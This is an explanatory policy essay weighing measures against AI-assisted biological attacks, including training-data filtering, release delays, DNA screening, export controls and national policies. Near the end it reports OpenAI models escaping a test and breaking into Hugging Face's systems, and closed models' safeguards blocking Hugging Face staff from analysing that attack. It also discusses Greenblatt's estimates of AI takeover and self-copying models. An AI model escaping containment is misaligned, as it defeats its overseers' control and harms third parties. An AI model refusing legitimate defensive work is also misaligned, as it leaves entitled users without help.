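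In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on the full collection of text and the others on filtered versions. The researchers filtered out documents that contained several terms associated with dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In one version, a small AI model rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

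The filtered models lost most of the dangerous knowledge the researchers wanted to remove, and did no better than guessing on the harder form of a test about biological threats. Their general knowledge outside biology, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably decline. They also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate tampering as models whose dangerous knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. The researchers also tried teaching a model false facts about dangerous biology, but this brought no clear extra benefit.

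The test covers harmless facts related to biological weapons, so it measures knowledge rather than the ability to guide someone through a project. It is also easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right on the public version. O'Brien and colleagues had to discard the questions that models could guess. Their models were also much smaller than current ones such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more than 400 times as large.

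A follow-up suggests that filtering removes more capability from larger models, at least among biological design tools. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on protein data with and without viral proteins. Models normally get better at predicting how a mutation changes a protein as they get larger. The filtered models got 99 per cent of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent for viral ones.

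However, most of the measured loss was in one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. For several other families, the loss was small or the results were too uncertain to show whether there was one. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as moderately effective, but not durable against someone with relevant data and modest resources.

Developers may be able to make the effect of filtering last longer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a method that actively suppresses a subject during training as well as filtering it out. The experiment used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. The missing knowledge was more than 20 times as hard to restore as after filtering alone, though stronger suppression also somewhat reduced the model's performance on other text. The model had one billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on a leading chatbot.

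Filtering a model's training data works best against a lone attacker with little expertise, who gets less useful help from the model and probably can't restore the missing knowledge. It does much less against a state, which may already employ people with that knowledge. An organised group with a good programmer but no virologist would be somewhere in between. But if anyone published a copy of the model with the knowledge restored, even a beginner could download it. Filtering also gives no protection if an equally capable unfiltered model is already public, so it would help most if the leading Chinese developers did it too.

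### Testing and delaying a release

Testing a model protects against attackers only if a bad result changes what the developer does. The tests also focus on novices, so a good result is stronger evidence about lone attackers than about a state's virologists.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews will be ineffective unless governments also ban models that fail them. It quotes the usual objection, from the AI reporter Tony Peng, that banning these models would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". The article replies that governments ban guns even though some criminals still get them.

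Comparing a ban on open-weight models to gun control makes the ban look more effective than it would be, because a model file can be copied at no cost, while a gun has to be made or bought. But a very large model needs many expensive chips to run, and most people would have to rent them. A government could prohibit the companies that host models from offering any that had failed a safety test. That would hinder a lone attacker far more than a foreign state with its own computers.

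Delaying a model's release postpones the risk from lone attackers. Suppose that publishing the model would lead to 12,000 expected deaths a year from their attacks, as Righetti's median estimates imply for the first open-weight model able to help such attackers. Waiting six months would then avert about 6,000 deaths. If a rival published an equally good model after two months, the delay would avert only about 2,000. The benefit could be larger if governments used the time to improve their defences, but a developer that waits alone cannot make them do so.

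Developers also have options between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. *Beyond the Binary* argues for releasing models in tiers, together with technical safeguards and better preparation by society. A developer could give a copy to verified laboratories but not to the public. Checking identities should stop most lone attackers. It may also work better than filters against state scientists, whose questions look like ordinary research but whose employer may be on a list of banned institutions. The weakness is that every laboratory with a copy is another place to steal it from.

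### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening applies when an attacker tries to turn a digital plan into physical material, so it works the same way whichever AI model the attacker used, and it still works after a dangerous model is public. Forecasters thought it could substantially cut the risk from AI-assisted attacks, especially if governments made it compulsory.

Screening is mainly a defence against lone attackers and small groups, who depend on outside suppliers. A state with good laboratories depends on them much less. It may still be useful against an isolated state that has to import what it needs, and against an insider working without his employer's knowledge.

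Badly designed rules can hinder this kind of work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that American regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. This is plausible because the people who test models and screen orders need to share information about dangerous organisms, often with foreign colleagues.

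### Where export controls can still act

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a technology abroad. No licence can bring back a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a September article on the legal website Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that the controls can still work after a model's publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

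Because anyone can copy published weights, the two plausible chokepoints left are unpublished models and the chips needed to run published ones.

In June 2026, according to Khawam, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later reversed the decision. The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a closed model completely, but also that a restriction aimed at foreigners can cut off everyone else. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes officials as balancing the risk of controlling too little, which arms an enemy, against the risk of controlling too much, which does equally serious damage.

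In November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop countries from getting round US restrictions by using advanced American chips remotely, in data centres elsewhere. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule covers countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the four that the State Department names in its report on biological weapons.

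Chip controls suit the problem better than controls on weights, because chips are physical objects that somebody has to sell or rent out. But they are mainly meant to slow the training of new models, which takes many thousands of chips, and a weapons programme needs only a single rack to run a published model. A government that can't get enough chips to compete with OpenAI might well get enough to fill a rack. The controls should therefore make private use slower and more expensive for middle powers and isolated states, but they probably won't prevent it.

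Export controls do even less about lone attackers, many of whom live in the country imposing the controls. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls export restrictions on open models porous and ineffective. It proposes instead assessing the risk of each model and choosing a suitable way to release it. That approach is better against lone attackers, if someone can make developers follow it.

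### Intelligence, attribution and inspections

Police and intelligence agencies can stop an attack whether or not the attacker has a good AI model. They have the best chance against organised groups, because every additional member might talk, travel or become an informer. Many lone attackers also give themselves away beforehand, though the police lose one possible source of warning if the attacker runs his model privately.

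Attribution means working out who was behind an attack. It deters governments, which have cities, economies and allies to lose, but does little to deter somebody who expects to die or wants society to collapse. Even a government might hope to escape blame, given that experts still can't agree where Covid-19 came from. Better forensic science would reduce that hope and make a state less willing to hand a weapon to a militia.

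Treaty verification works almost entirely against states, mainly those with large programmes. The treaty affects terrorists only indirectly, through an article that requires each member to outlaw biological weapons on its own territory. Neither inspections nor attribution depends on what happens to open-weight models, so both would still be useful if every attempt to control the weights failed.

### Pandemic defences

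Vaccines, early detection of outbreaks, protective masks and cleaner indoor air reduce deaths from a contagious disease, whether terrorists or a state released it, it escaped from a laboratory, or it arose naturally. A state might design a virus to evade existing vaccines, but the protection from masks and cleaner air doesn't depend on the details of the virus.

Suppose one programme would cut deaths from every epidemic by a tenth, while another, at the same cost, would only halve the risk from lone attackers. The second saves more lives only if lone attackers account for over a fifth of all expected epidemic deaths. If a natural pandemic kills 30 million people once a century, that is an average of 300,000 deaths a year. Righetti's model gives an average of about 58,000 for lone attackers with AI help, which would be roughly a sixth of the total. The general programme would therefore save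 slightly more lives, even before counting the risk from states. The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why a government can justify general defences without deciding which attacker is worse.

Early warning systems are less useful against weapons that don't spread from person to person. They won't save someone an assassin has poisoned with a toxin, and they may give doctors little time to treat people who have breathed in anthrax.

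### Current policy in the United States, the European Union and China

As of December 2026, none of the three has a general ban on publishing the weights of highly capable models.

The US government has been much harder on Chinese open-weight developers in words than in law. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July, after senior officials accused Moonshot of copying American models, the Treasury secretary said sanctions were an option. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese company over the copying. Officials had relied instead on measures such as procurement bans and support for American competitors. These policies respond to copying and commercial rivalry, and have little to do with biology.

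American open-weight models face even fewer restrictions. They are reportedly exempt from the government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). This is odd from a biosecurity point of view, because a developer can fix a problem in a closed model after release but not in an open one. A compulsory licence might also be challenged in court. According to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, and any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

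The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers publish weights. It exempts open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The developers of those models have to assess and reduce serious risks, including help with biological weapons. A developer who couldn't make an open-weight model safe enough might therefore have to keep it off the European market, though people in Europe could still download a copy from elsewhere.

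China's position matters most because its companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading his call for openness as a decision to accept any risk.

In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. But already public technology would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simplified licences, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final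 version seems to have appeared by early December.

In the meantime, exporters have to register certain transfers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes a state-linked account as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registration for open releases. So China now has a way to stop a release, but it has not used it to end open releases. The commerce ministry's stated worry about misuse was malicious software. The draft also covers some technology involving pathogens, but lists it separately from AI models.

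### What restriction would cost

Open-weight models let researchers outside the big companies examine a model's internal workings and retrain it, which an ordinary account with a closed model doesn't allow. They also help defenders. Uren reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face asked leading closed models to analyse the attack, their safeguards hindered the work because they couldn't distinguish its staff from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. Filters that block biology questions could similarly hinder a biologist studying an outbreak.

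Competition is another benefit. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that open weights spread AI through the economy and give users more control over it. An article published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls policies that hold back American open-weight companies the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI. Microsoft profits from renting out the computers that run open-weight models, so it has an interest in this debate, as do the closed developers on the other side. Uren cites a source close to the Trump administration who said that every few months, leading labs or their allies lobby the administration to ban open-weight models.

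The June order against Anthropic gave customers an unusually strong reason to avoid depending on a few companies, because a decision in Washington cut off customers around the world from two leading models. According to another article in Lawfare, the reversal did not restore trust, and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Such customers want these models because nobody can take them back, which is also what makes the models dangerous.

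CFG, a European think tank, points out that Europe would be swapping one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically. Beijing can't withdraw models that Europeans have already downloaded, but it can block the release of new ones.

### Greenblatt's case for accepting the biological cost

Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, but still thinks the benefits of releasing them probably outweigh the harm. The economic benefits alone would not be enough, because Greenblatt values the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that publishing the weights would add that much to the world economy.

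The deciding benefit of open weights is to AI safety. They let outside researchers study how to prevent AI systems from seizing control from humanity, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems eventually seize control at roughly 30 per cent, so even a slight reduction in that chance could save more people than the biological attacks would kill.

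Greenblatt expects AI takeover and similar disasters to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. If open-weight models caused 100,000 deaths a year for five years, they would only have to reduce that expected toll by 0.03 per cent to make up for it. For somebody who expects AI to kill 0.1 per cent of humanity, the reduction would have to be more than 6 per cent. Most of the disagreement will therefore be about how dangerous AI is in general rather than about biology.

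One reader objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models of the time and mostly worked with small ones, which were less capable and wouldn't be able to help a bioterrorist until later. If so, developers could publish small models with the virology filtered out and still provide most of the research benefit. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use fairly large models and will probably use bigger ones as their tools improve, but agreed that this is quite uncertain. The objection seems right to me, within limits, because it offers a way to get much of the benefit with less of the risk.

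Greenblatt concedes other weaknesses in the argument. AI companies could give safety researchers better private access to closed models, which would make open weights less necessary. Open weights also help people outside the big companies build more powerful AI, which may bring the larger danger closer. Greenblatt also thinks release will probably do more harm than good once models can speed up AI progress by about half, or can survive and copy themselves without human help.

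The people who would die in an epidemic have not agreed to take that risk for the sake of AI research. Greenblatt calls releasing an open-weight model at this level of ability a unilateral and aggressive act unless an impartial and legitimate body approves it, and declines to campaign for it. Greenblatt advises only that people who worry mainly about AI takeover shouldn't use their influence to fight such models. Greenblatt also wants any company that publishes one to filter out virology data and push for better synthesis screening.

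### Which measures depend on the ranking

Pandemic defences and better security in laboratories that hold dangerous organisms are worth paying for whichever actor matters more. So is testing models before release, since it is cheap compared with training them and release cannot be undone. Synthesis screening and data filtering work mainly against lone attackers and small groups, but they cost so little that they would be justified even if states were the larger danger.

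The value of other measures depends much more on whether lone attackers or states account for most of the added risk. If lone attackers do, it makes sense to hold back models that teach beginners well and to make hosting companies monitor their users. If states do, those steps don't address most of the risk. Chip controls, inspections and intelligence on foreign laboratories then deserve more funding, and companies should test how much their models help experts. A long delay to open-weight releases is the hardest measure to judge, because it has large drawbacks and is least effective against states that can steal a model or train their own.

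The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Measure | Lone attacker | Organised group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Moderate, while no equal unfiltered model is public | Some | Little |
| Testing before release | Useful if a bad result stops the release | Useful if a bad result stops the release | Little, because few tests involve experts |
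| Delaying release | Moderate, until a rival publishes | Moderate, until a rival publishes | Most for middle powers, almost none for leading ones |
| Access only for verified users | Strong | Moderate | Some |
| Synthesis screening | Strong | Moderate | Little, except perhaps for isolated states |
| Export controls on chips | Almost none | Little | Some for middle powers and isolated states |
| Intelligence and policing | Moderate | Strong | Moderate, with a record of large errors |
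| Attribution | Little | Some, if the group has something to lose | Moderate |
| Treaty verification | Almost none | Almost none | Some, mainly against large programmes |
| Pandemic defences | Strong if the agent is contagious | Strong if the agent is contagious | Strong against epidemics and accidents, little against assassinations |
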